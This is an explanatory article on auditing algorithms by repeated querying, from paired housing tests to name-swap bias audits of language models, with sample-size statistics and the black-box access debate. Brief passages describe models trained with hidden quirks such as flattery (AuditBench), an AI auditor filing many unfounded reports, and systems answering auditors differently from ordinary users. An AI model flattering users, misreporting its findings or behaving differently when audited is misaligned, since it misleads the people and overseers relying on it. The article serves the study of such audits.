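# Auditing algorithms by repeated querying, and its use to measure which groups language models underrepresent

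## What an audit by repeated querying is

An algorithm audit is a study of a computer system from the outside. A researcher sends the system many chosen inputs, records the outputs, and infers from the pattern how the system works and what effects it may have on people. Social scientists and computer scientists have audited search engines, advertising networks, online marketplaces and ride-hailing apps, often to look for discrimination. They have also audited language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In much of that work since 2023, researchers have given a model opinion surveys and compared its answers with those of real demographic groups to find how well the answers represent each group's views.

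*Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021), a guide to the method, defines auditing as "repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output in order to draw conclusions" about its hidden workings and possible effects. The auditor typically has only black-box access, meaning they can choose inputs and see outputs. The system's owner need not consent and may not know about the audit.

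An ordinary software test passes or fails on each case. For example, a tester might check that a loan program rejects an application with no income entered. An auditor of the same program would send thousands of applications and compare approval rates between groups of applicants, because no single rejection shows that the program as a whole is biased. Metaxa and colleagues also distinguish audits from A/B tests, in which a company shows its users two versions of a page and measures how they behave. An auditor studies the system rather than its users.

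An algorithm audit only loosely resembles an accounting audit. A financial or compliance auditor checks internal records against an existing standard. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying social scientists' audit method to internet platforms, and noted that algorithms had no agreed counterpart to accounting standards. An auditor who finds that a platform treats two groups differently must therefore still argue that the difference is wrong. Usage of the term is not strict, though. Metaxa and colleagues, whose later paper has the same main title, also count the US Government Accountability Office's reviews of federal spending as audits.

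### From paired testers to fictitious résumés

The method began with housing. Oh and Yinger (2015), in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*, trace the first published fair-housing audits to a civil rights committee in East Manhattan. The committee sent a Black person or couple to a real estate broker to ask about apartments of a certain type, then sent a white tester to the same office with an identical request. In November 1953 and March 1954 it tested 27 firms this way and found discrimination at 22. In 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development used the technique in a national study, with 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas (Turner and James, 2015, *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement*).

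Two testers can get different treatment for reasons that have nothing to do with race. Someone may rent the apartment between the two visits, or the agent may be in a hurry. Counting every test in which the white tester did better would therefore overstate discrimination, so many researchers subtract the share of tests in which the minority tester did better. Turner and James describe a more direct check from the national study of 2000. In two metropolitan areas, researchers sent a third tester of the same race as one of the first two and measured how differently agents treated the two same-race testers. The results suggested that most, if not all, of the treatment favoring minority testers was random. A language model can also give two different answers to one question, so auditors can measure this random variation by asking the same question twice with nothing changed.

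Paired testing cannot fully isolate the effect of race, because two testers always differ in other ways. Testers also often know what the study is about, which may affect how they act. A correspondence audit avoids both problems by replacing the testers with letters, emails or applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, such as a name. The earliest example Oh and Yinger found is a British study of hiring from 1970.

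In 2004 the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan published *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, the correspondence audit that later inspired work on software. Between July 2001 and May 2002 they sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. For most advertisements they chose two stronger and two weaker résumés, then randomly gave one of each pair a distinctively African-American name and the other a distinctively white name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates of the 1970s and asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Jerome, which was distinctively African-American in the birth records but not to the people they asked.

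Employers called back 9.65 percent of the résumés with white names and 6.45 percent of those with African-American names, a ratio of 1.5. The authors estimated that a white name increased callbacks as much as eight extra years of experience did. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white names but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for African-American names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

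This gap is hard to see at any one employer. For 83 percent of the advertisements, nobody got a callback. About 8.4 percent of employers favored the white names and 3.5 percent favored the African-American ones, so the outcome at any one of them could have been due to chance. Across all the advertisements, the imbalance was far too large to be due to chance. Because the researchers assigned the names to résumés at random, the name itself must have caused the gap.

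How employers interpreted the names is less certain. Bertrand and Mullainathan concede that they varied how strongly a name suggests race, not race itself, and that many African-Americans don't have a name that suggests their race. They also measured only callbacks, so they can't say how the names affected job offers or wages.

### Five designs for auditing a platform

An algorithm audit usually examines a single system, such as Google's search engine, whereas the housing studies sampled hundreds of landlords and agents to estimate how common discrimination was. Sandvig and colleagues describe five ways to audit such a system.

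| Design | What the researcher does | What the researcher can see |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Obtains and reads the algorithm | The rules as written, but seldom their effect on real data |
| Noninvasive user audit | Surveys users, or collects their records with consent | What real users received, but not why |
| Scraping audit | Runs a script that sends repeated queries | What the platform returns to direct requests, which may differ from what users get |
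| Sock puppet audit | Runs programs that pose as users with assigned traits | The effect of a trait the researcher controls, even a sensitive one |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits people to act as the testers | The effect of an assigned trait as human users meet it, at a higher cost |

The paper gives reasons to doubt code audits, though they sound like the most thorough of these methods. No engineer writes a line telling the program to discriminate against users who are not white. Harmful behavior may arise only when the code runs on particular data, in which case reading the code alone will not reveal it. Even after Reddit published part of its ranking algorithm, expert programmers disagreed publicly about what that part did. Some of them ended up feeding data into the code and observing the results, which is close to an audit by querying.

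The authors preferred crowdsourcing, largely for legal reasons. In 2014 they feared that using scripts and fake accounts would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, but thought that paying people to do the same searches would not. That fear has since eased. Metaxa and colleagues cite a 2020 federal court ruling that discrimination studies of this kind do not violate the act.

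Most audits of language models resemble scraping audits because a script sends thousands of prompts to the model. Sandvig and colleagues criticized scraping because it involves no random assignment and so provides little evidence about causes. But a researcher who writes every prompt can randomly assign what varies between them, and several teams have done so by swapping names in otherwise identical prompts. The closest equivalent to a code audit is inspecting the model's internal numbers. There are billions of them, and they are harder to interpret than ranking code.

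### One audit, step by step

*Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) describes an audit of Google's advertising system that shows each stage of the method. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, had searched for her own name and found an advertisement from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records, falsely implying that she had an arrest record. She asked whether such advertisements appear more often for names associated with Black people than for names associated with white people, and started from the hypothesis that they do not.

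Sweeney then collected the names of real people, because the advertisements appeared only for exact combinations of first and last name, and invented names might have triggered none. She took 63 first names, most of them from Bertrand and Mullainathan and from a study of Californian birth records, and searched the web for people with those names, which gave her 2,184 full names. She checked whether the first names signaled race by looking at photographs of the people where she could find them. In the photographs, 88 percent of the people with Black-associated first names appeared Black, and 96 percent of those with white-associated names appeared white.

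She then searched for each full name once on google.com and once on reuters.com, a news site that carries Google's advertisements. She repeated the search across different names but did not search for the same name many times, so she could not measure how much the advertisements for one person vary from one search to the next. Before every search she cleared the browser's cache and cookies, the files a browser keeps from earlier visits, to make earlier searches less likely to influence later ones. She saved copies of the pages and recorded 5,337 advertisements in total.

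For the comparison she used the 1,126 Instant Checkmate advertisements that appeared on Reuters. The word "arrest" appeared in 291 of the 488 shown for Black-associated names (60 percent) and in 308 of the 638 shown for white-associated names (48 percent). If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would turn up less than once in a thousand such studies. The significance test uses these two counts, which add up to 599, but elsewhere the paper gives the total number of "arrest" advertisements on Reuters as 544. On google.com, where far fewer advertisements appeared, 92 percent of those for Black-associated names suggested an arrest, compared with 80 percent for white-associated names.

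An outside auditor has to be most careful in the last step, inference. Sweeney could conclude that the system as a whole delivered "arrest" advertisements unequally, but she could not determine who or what was responsible. Instant Checkmate maintained that it gave Google the same texts for groups of last names, without regard to first names. Metaxa and colleagues point out that the company might have targeted certain names on purpose, or that Google's software might have learned which texts users clicked more often for which names. Either would lead to the same advertisements, so an auditor cannot distinguish them by searches alone.

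### What an auditor of a language model is querying

A language model is a program that continues text. The text a user supplies is the prompt. The model divides the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer is complete.

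In most settings the pick is a random draw, called sampling, and a number called the temperature controls how random it is. If the model gives token *i* a score *z<sub>i</sub>*, the token's probability at temperature *T* is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens are in play, "Yes" and "No", with probabilities of 70 and 30 percent at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the same scores give about 84 and 16 percent. As the temperature approaches zero the answer is always "Yes". An auditor who reports how often a model said "Yes" is therefore reporting a fact about the model and the temperature together.

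Models also come in two broad kinds. A base model has learned only to continue text like that in its training data, which is mostly web pages, books and code. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots, by training it further on examples of good replies and on ratings of its own replies. Given a survey question, a base model tends to produce text that would plausibly follow the question on a page. An instruction-tuned model tends to produce the kind of reply its later training rewarded, which on a political question may be a refusal to take sides.

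An auditor usually wants an answer distribution, the share of answers each option of a question receives. There are four common ways to obtain one, called elicitation methods. For example, a question might offer option A for stricter gun laws and option B for looser ones.

- Option probabilities: the researcher reads off the probabilities the model gives to the tokens "A" and "B" directly after the question, and rescales them to add up to one. A single query yields the whole distribution. Many commercial services hide these numbers, however, and the method ignores whatever the model would have written before or after the letter.
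- Sampled answers: the researcher asks the question, say, a hundred times at a temperature above zero and counts the replies. This works through any chat service but costs a hundred queries.
- Stated percentages: the researcher asks the model what percentage of people, or of some group, would choose each option. The reply is an estimate about other people, and need not match how often the model itself picks each option.
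- Free text: the researcher lets the model write a few sentences about gun laws, and a person or a second program then sorts the text into A, B or neither. This comes closest to ordinary use, at the price of whatever errors the sorting adds.

The four may not agree. For example, a model may output A in 95 of 100 samples but also output an estimate that 60 percent of Americans would pick A.

### Three meanings of "underrepresented"

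People who say that a language model underrepresents a group may mean that few of the texts in its training data come from members of that group or describe them. They may instead mean that the group's views differ greatly from the model's default answers, which it gives when the prompt names no group. OpinionQA, a 2023 set of questions from American opinion polls, helped to establish this second sense, and researchers who use it call a group underrepresented when its answers differ from the model's more than other groups' answers do. Or they may mean that the model portrays the group badly when someone asks it to speak as a member, for example by giving every member the same opinion.

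A model can represent a group well by one measure and poorly by another. For example, if 60 percent of a religious minority support a policy and a model's default answers support it 62 percent of the time, the minority is well represented as measured by its distance from the default answers. But if a researcher then tells the model to answer as a member of that minority and support jumps to 95 percent, the model portrays the group poorly, which the researcher could not have detected from the default answers. Neither measure shows how many texts by members of the minority the model learned from.

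Sparse training data may well cause both other problems, but outsiders can rarely check this because most developers do not publish their data. Audits by querying therefore mainly measure how far the model's default answers are from a group's views and how well the model portrays the group on request.

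## What can be inferred from queries alone

An auditor who compares a language model with a group of people usually has only prompts and answers. These can support some claims, though often only with many more queries than researchers expect. Other claims require additional evidence, however many queries the auditor sends.

### The formal setting

In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur treat the system as a function *f*. They define black-box access as the ability to choose inputs *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>N</sub>* and observe the outputs *f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>), …, *f*(*x<sub>N</sub>*) "but nothing further". The auditor does not see the code, the training data or the model's internal numbers. For a language model, *f*(*x*) is a probability distribution over possible answers, and each query returns one random draw from it.

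The auditor can then write a claim about the system as a condition to test. One of Cen and Alur's examples is a limit on the gap between two groups:

|E[*f*(*x*) | *G*<sub>1</sub>] − E[*f*(*x*) | *G*<sub>2</sub>]| ≤ *η*

Suppose *f*(*x*) is 1 when a hiring program recommends an applicant and 0 when it does not. The two terms are the recommendation rates for groups *G*<sub>1</sub> and *G*<sub>2</sub>, and *η* is the largest gap the auditor will tolerate. If *η* is 5 percentage points, a program that recommends 40 percent of men and 47 percent of women fails.

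These averages are meaningful only if the auditor specifies which inputs they cover. The program might treat men and women alike when they apply for nursing jobs but not when they apply for engineering jobs, so the average gap between them depends on the mix of applications. Similarly, a model's average support for gun control depends on the questions asked as well as on the model.

### Rates, differences and causes

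If an auditor draws prompts at random from a defined collection, the share of "Yes" answers estimates the rate for the whole collection. The precision depends on how many prompts the auditor draws and hardly at all on how large the collection is. The auditor can estimate the difference between two groups' rates in the same way.

An auditor can also estimate the effect of one part of a prompt by varying it and holding the rest fixed. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not send an employer the same résumé under two names without arousing suspicion. With a model that keeps no memory between sessions, an auditor can send the same prompt many times under each name. The difference in how often the model gives a particular answer estimates the causal effect of the name in that prompt.

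An auditor cannot tell from the outputs why the effect occurs. Two models could give identical answers to every prompt the auditor tried, even if one responds differently to a name because of its training texts and the other because of the ratings that shaped its replies. The auditor also cannot tell from the outputs what the developers intended. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, count intent among the blind spots of black-box audits and point out that intent is a factor in culpability under much of US law.

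### Inputs nobody tried

One bad output can prove that a system breaks a rule. Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, give the example of a flight-search site whose stated rule is to rank flights by price. A single flight listed above a cheaper one is enough to show that the site does not follow this rule.

Le Merrer and colleagues note that when *N* queries turn up no violation, the auditor typically learns only that violations are rarer than about 1 in *N*. For 95 percent confidence, the bound is looser, at about 3 in *N*. After 1,000 queries with no violation, a model might still produce violations on 0.3 percent of prompts, which would be 3,000 a day for a service that receives a million prompts a day.

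A proof in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) covers the case where the possible inputs are finite and the auditor knows nothing about the function beyond its replies. To certify that the function never fails, the auditor must query every input, since the last one might be the exception. If *w* of *M* inputs fail, the probability that *B* randomly chosen queries miss all of them is

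C(*M* − *w*, *B*) / C(*M*, *B*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For example, suppose 100 prompts in a collection of one million produce a slur. An auditor who tries 10,000 of the million has a 37 percent chance of missing all 100, and finds only one on average.

This limit matters greatly for rare failures but much less for underrepresentation, which concerns a model's answers across many questions. A few strange replies among thousands barely change the average.

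An auditor has to extrapolate to say anything about particular inputs that nobody tried. One way is to build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the audited one, and study that instead. This can work well when the inputs are simple. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained models to predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 facts about each patient. They then had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, write surrogates for these models using queries alone. The surrogates accounted for 97.6 percent of the variation in the models' predictions for patients outside the training data. Extrapolating from tried prompts to untried ones is far less reliable when the audited model is a language model, because it accepts any text.

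### How many queries a comparison needs

Suppose a model answers "Yes" to 50 percent of prompts that mention one group and 55 percent of prompts that mention another. To plan an audit that would detect this gap, the auditor first chooses two probabilities. Auditors usually set the chance of reporting a difference where none exists at 5 percent, and the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, called power, at 80 percent.

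Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions a comparison requires. For two separate sets of independent queries it reduces to

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*σ*<sub>1</sub>² + *σ*<sub>2</sub>²) / *δ*²

where *n* is the number of queries per group, *δ* is the gap, and *σ*² is the variance of a single answer. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the two error rates. A yes-or-no answer with a true rate *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.25 near 50 percent. For a 5-point gap, *n* is therefore 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 queries per group.

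Because the gap is squared, halving it quadruples the cost:

| Independent queries per group | Smallest gap detectable near 50 percent, with 80 percent power |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20 points |
| 400 | 10 points |
| 1,570 | 5 points |
| 6,280 | 2.5 points |

Rates far from 50 percent vary less and need fewer queries. Telling 10 percent from 15 percent takes about 680 per group.

An audit with too small a sample can miss a gap between groups or find one in the wrong direction. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of a program that predicted whether people released from prison would reoffend. The program labeled Black people as likely reoffenders more often than white people, by 7 percentage points. Yet over 10 percent of audits with 1,000 records, and 25 percent of those with 500, found a gap in the opposite direction. Sampling error alone would produce fewer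 reversals. The rest probably occurred because the simulation also retrained the program on different splits of the data and resampled the records.

### Why repeated queries are worth less

The figure of 1,570 assumes that each query supplies fresh information. In practice an auditor might write 20 wordings of a question and send each one 80 times. Answers to the same wording tend to resemble each other, because a wording that pushes the model toward "Yes" does so every time. Statisticians measure the resemblance with a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if the wording makes no difference and 1 if it fully determines the answer. With *m* queries per wording and *n* queries in total, the effective sample size is

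*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

For 1,600 queries, with 80 per wording and a correlation of 0.1 between answers to the same wording, the effective sample size is 1,600 / 8.9, or about 180. An auditor who estimates one group's rate from these answers has a margin of error of 7.3 points. Treating all the answers as independent would give 2.5 points.

Repeating the same 20 wordings more often barely helps, since even a million queries would be worth only 200 independent ones. Spreading the 1,600 queries over 200 wordings, each sent eight times, helps a great deal and makes them worth about 940 independent queries.

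Effects of this size occur in real tests. Miller examined a reading test in which many questions concern the same passage and found that the standard error of a model's score was 1.34 points. Treating the questions as independent gave 0.44, about a third of the correct value.

Wording distorts comparisons between groups less if the auditor uses the same wordings for both. If a wording raises both groups' "Yes" rates by the same amount, its effect cancels out when the auditor subtracts one rate from the other. The effect does not cancel if it differs between the groups, which the auditor can check by calculating the gap separately for each wording.

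The choice of questions has a similar effect. Miller divides the uncertainty in an average score into a part from which questions the auditor happened to pick and a part from the randomness of each answer. Repeating the questions reduces only the second part. Suppose each question's "Yes" rate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. Asking every question twice then cuts the variance of the average by a third, and further repetition can cut it by at most two-thirds. Reading the option probabilities directly gives the full two-thirds reduction with one query per question.

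Setting the temperature to zero also stops the answers from varying, but Miller advises against it. In the same example, a question that the model answered "Yes" 60 percent of the time becomes one that it answers "Yes" every time. The "Yes" rates then differ more between questions, which triples the part of the variance that repetition cannot remove. The auditor is also measuring the model at a setting that its users may never encounter.

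### Many groups, and results that find nothing

Audits of opinion usually compare a model with dozens of groups defined by traits such as age, religion and income. Suppose the model treats 20 groups alike, and the auditor tests each one separately at the 5 percent level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64 percent. With 60 groups it is 95 percent, and the auditor should expect about three false alarms.

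Testing many groups can produce false alarms by chance, and two standard corrections limit them. Holm's procedure sorts the results by *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if no real difference exists. With 20 tests, the smallest *p*-value must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. Only the results before the first failure count as findings, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 percent. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient, limiting the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It suits a search for groups that deserve further study, while Holm's is better for supporting an accusation that a model underrepresents a particular group.

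Either correction works only if it covers every test the auditor ran. If an auditor tests 60 groups but corrects for only the three most striking ones, the correction does almost nothing. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore adjusts for all the comparisons a user runs, including those the user might leave out of a report. The adjustment increases the number of queries needed. Under the simplest version, which holds each of 20 tests to a significance threshold of 0.05/20, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 2,990 independent queries per group instead of 1,570.

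More queries cannot make up for a small number of survey respondents. If a survey includes only 100 members of a religious minority, its estimate of their views has a margin of error of almost 10 points. Even with unlimited queries and no correction for multiple tests, the smallest gap an auditor could reliably detect would be about 14 points, and only surveying more members of the group would lower it.

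A result of "no significant difference" is hard to interpret by itself. An audit with 200 independent queries per group would miss a 10-point gap about half the time, so finding no gap is weak evidence that none exists. Readers also need to know the smallest gap the audit had a good chance of finding, which here is 14 points.

Cen and Alur make a related criticism of a New York City law that requires yearly bias audits of hiring software. The city's rules require enough data to make an audit "statistically significant" but do not specify the hypothesis to be tested. A significance test can reject the hypothesis that the software is fair but cannot confirm it, so if the software is fair, no amount of data will produce a statistically significant result except by chance.

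The paper suggests that a regulator could presume that a system is biased until the data show otherwise. An auditor would then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerated gap. With 1,570 independent queries per group and an observed gap of 1 point, the 95 percent interval runs from −2.5 to 4.5 points, which rules out a gap of 5. With 200 queries per group, it runs from about −9 to 11 and does not rule out a gap of 5. The audited company benefits from giving auditors as little data as possible if the law presumes fairness, but from giving them more if the law presumes bias.

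### Whether black-box access is enough

Researchers disagree about how much access auditors should have. Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the least an auditor should receive, because it offers the "greatest amount of flexibility with the least amount of ambiguity". Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that serious audits need more. They distinguish three further kinds of access:

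- Grey-box access gives limited internal information, such as the probabilities of possible answers.
- White-box access gives the whole model, including its internal numbers and the ability to train it further.
- Outside-the-box access gives information about how developers built and tested the model, including the training data.

The two positions are compatible in principle, since black-box access could be the minimum an audit needs and still not be enough. Cen and Alur accept that it is sometimes too little, and they disagree with Casper and colleagues mainly about how often.

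Cen and Alur's best argument is that auditors can learn how a finished model behaves only from the model itself. Developers can train very different models on the same data, so an auditor who sees only the data cannot tell which one they got. This is persuasive for claims about outputs. They also point out that the same queries work on any model, however its developers built it, so an auditor can put identical survey questions to competing products. But they go too far when they write that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice. An audited party may answer auditors differently from other users. Even if it doesn't, real users may write prompts quite unlike the auditor's.

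Casper and colleagues' central objection is that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by trying them. They add that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. Both points are correct for a claim that a model never does something, but they are much weaker against a claim about an average. A claim about an average mainly requires the assumption that the auditor chose the prompts at random from a defined collection. The hard part is choosing a collection that resembles what people actually ask.

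They also warn that results depend on how evaluators design their prompts. This is a serious problem for opinion surveys, but white-box access does not remove it, because an auditor who examines a model's internal activity must still choose the prompts that produce that activity.

Their remaining objections concern causes and repairs. With black-box access, an auditor cannot test a model separately from a filter that screens its answers. If the system refuses to discuss abortion, the auditor cannot tell whether the developer should change the model or the filter. Asking the model to explain its answer does not solve this, because such explanations often don't match how it reached the answer. These objections are sound, but they apply only to explaining or fixing a gap, and an auditor can measure the gap without knowing its source.

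Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of white-box access with a model that may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. To support the claim that it doesn't, an auditor limited to queries can only accumulate examples. It would be stronger evidence if nothing in the model's internal activity distinguished conservative users from liberal ones. But finding such a distinction would not show that the model flatters them. When users state their politics, the internal activity very probably does reflect them, so the auditor must then query the model to learn whether its answers change.

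Two experiments in 2026 tested what auditors gain from deeper access. Liu and Yang made 24 copies of their stroke models and planted one flaw in each. In some copies, the model underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, so that a predicted risk of 50 percent became 27 percent. GPT-6 Astra, which was not told about the flaws, found them in 69 of 72 runs using only queries. A script written to look for these types of flaw found all 24. When the researchers also gave GPT-6 Astra the internal numbers of two unaltered models, its surrogates explained only slightly more of the variation, 95.1 percent instead of 94.7 percent.

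The same experiment shows that an open-ended search can produce unreliable reports. GPT-6 Astra reported 1,089 problems that the researchers could check, and 60 percent failed the check. Most of the failures were real features of the models but too small to meet the threshold. For 15 percent of the 1,089 reports, the researchers could not find the described feature in the model at all.

The second experiment, reported in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), used 56 language models, each trained to have one unusual behavior, such as flattery. An AI agent tried to identify each model's behavior and did best with tools that sent the model many varied prompts. Tools that examined or altered the model's internal activity helped in some cases but did worse overall. This is evidence more about current tools than about access itself, because white-box access includes the ability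 to query and so cannot provide less information than querying alone. The agent also sometimes failed to use informative evidence that its tools had found.

Later proposals match the auditor's access to the purpose of the audit. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that black-box access may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, and recommends deeper access when a model's abilities have grown sharply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine whole companies, with secure access to internal records and staff, and that findings expire once the system has changed enough to undermine them. Both papers are mainly about safety and security, where one rare failure can be disastrous. An audit of average opinions can tolerate more uncertainty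 about rare cases.

Deeper access would still help such an audit. Charnock and colleagues note that answer probabilities let evaluators estimate a model's behavior directly instead of sampling it, although they can reveal details of the model's design that a company wants to protect. With access to the training data, auditors could also count the texts by or about a group that the model had learned from.

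## Experiments that change only the group signal

A correspondence audit of a language model measures whether the model treats groups unequally, not how far its answers are from a group's opinions. For example, nearly all of a model's answers might support a policy that 80 percent of a religious group opposes. That model underrepresents the group's views, but it may score job applicants from the group exactly as it scores everyone else. Another model might match the group's opinions closely and still give applicants from the group lower scores.

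These experiments give stronger evidence than a comparison of survey answers about whether a group signal changes a model's output, but they cannot show whose views the model reflects. Researchers who audit the opinions models express face many of the same design problems.

### How the experiment is built

The researcher starts with base profiles, which are applications without a name or any other sign of group membership. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) used 12 profiles for each of three fields: résumés for hiring, credit files for lending and descriptions of emergency patients for medical triage.

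Vohra and Ravikiran took their names from Lukk's *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a study of charitable aid that used 40 full names, five for each combination of four races and two genders. Lukk began with 533 names that survey respondents had rated and kept only those that clearly suggested one race. Lukk chose the five names in each combination that were closest to average in how competent and hardworking they sounded. Otherwise, a gap between groups might reflect how capable the names sound.

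Using several names per group also keeps a single name from skewing the results. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, had models rate patients' pain from 0 to 10. One model, Gemma 3 12B, rated every other group slightly higher than White men when only the name differed. Nearly all of this difference came from one White man's name, Greg Baker. The other groups averaged 0.133 points above Greg Baker but only 0.010 above Todd Walsh, another White man's name.

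The researcher then pairs every profile with every name. Twelve profiles and 40 names make 480 applications per field. Each group's average covers the same 12 profiles, so no group has stronger applications than another.

The model's output can be a score, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of several applicants. A score can reveal small differences that would change a decision only for applicants near the cutoff.

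The last step is a regression. If model *m* gives profile *i* the score *y* under name *j*, a typical form is

*y* = *α* + *β<sub>g</sub>* + *a<sub>i</sub>* + *b<sub>j</sub>* + *c<sub>m</sub>* + *ε*

where *g* is the group that the name signals. The coefficient *β<sub>g</sub>* is the average gap between that group and a reference group, usually White applicants. The terms *a*, *b* and *c* allow for profiles, names and models that have higher scores in general, and *ε* is the remaining variation. Without *b<sub>j</sub>*, the researcher might treat a thousand scores for five names as a thousand independent pieces of evidence about a group.

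### Early audits that disagreed

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used the applications of 801 real candidates for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application by changing names, titles and pronouns, and asked eight models to score each version from 1 to 5 for hiring. They also asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and the rate at which the answers matched the intended race and gender was usually above 90 percent.

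Women scored moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally scored moderately higher than White ones. The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, when the researchers reworded the prompt or replaced the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. In the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), they suggest that the cause may be developers' efforts to correct bias after initial training.

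Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Silicon Ceiling*, found the opposite for race with another version of GPT-3.5. They put 32 names on ten résumés and collected 48,000 scores from 1 to 100. When they asked the model for an overall rating, White names scored about one point higher than Asian, Black and Hispanic names. When they asked about an interview or a job offer, the race gaps were not statistically significant.

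Armstrong and colleagues found more and larger differences when they had the model write a résumé for each name. Of the 80 résumés it wrote for Asian names, 15 listed work and study in Asia, although they had told the model that the person was applying for a job in the United States. None of the résumés for White or Black names listed work or study abroad.

Later studies did not settle which groups the models favor. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés in which leading models favored women but disadvantaged Black men.

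One possible explanation is that newer models behave differently. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to call back applicants for real job postings, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5 called back only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The 13 models from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or one that favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points. But GPT-3.5 was the only model from 2023, so the study's evidence about older models comes from it alone.

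### Rating one at a time or ranking side by side

The same model sometimes gives conflicting results, which its age cannot explain. Lukk cites a 2024 study by Nghiem and colleagues in which two models preferred female names when choosing among candidates but assigned women lower salaries when judging them individually. Lukk suspected that the format of the question mattered and tested this with 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education.

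When 14 models rated the requests one at a time from 1 to 5, they scored Black claimants 0.09 points higher than White ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When the same models ranked requests side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions lower than White ones on average, or about one place lower in every 15 rankings. They placed Hispanic claimants 0.044 positions lower, which could be due to chance, and there was no gap for Black claimants.

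Lukk also had the models divide $10,000 among four claimants, so an equal share was $2,500. In transparent prompts, the requests were identical except for the names. In disguised prompts, the requests also described different situations, which Lukk balanced across groups so that no group had more pressing cases overall. The typical model split the money equally in every transparent prompt that varied race, but in only 2 percent of the disguised ones. The average race gap was $36 in transparent prompts and $121 in disguised ones.

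Some of that increase may be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, so random differences raise the average instead of canceling out. A model that splits the money equally has no random differences.

Lukk suggests that the models may have recognized the transparent prompts as bias tests, or that the prompts resembled bias tests in the models' training. Equal treatment may also be the right answer when only the names differ. Lukk argues that the equal splitting was specific to race and gender, because the models rarely split equally when the requests differed only in the cause of the need. But a cause, such as a layoff or a drinking problem, can affect a judgment of who deserves help, so a fairer comparison would vary another detail that, like a name, should not matter.

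### The test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs outside charitable aid. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two with public weights, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four applications at a time. Unlike Lukk, the researchers allowed ties.

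Before collecting data, the researchers chose one main test: whether the gap between Black and White applicants in hiring differed between rating and ranking. The gap differed by 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.15 to 0.17. They also planned 36 comparisons, covering three fields, three formats and four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men). None was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

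Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than White applicants' in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending, each about half the gap Lukk found for aid. Either gap would have counted as significant in a study that made only that comparison. In triage the gap was 0.003 points. The researchers accept that the results can reasonably be read as a small, consistent advantage in ratings. When they let two of the models reason before answering, the hiring gap for those models fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points, but they describe this check as exploratory.

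### What the null result excludes

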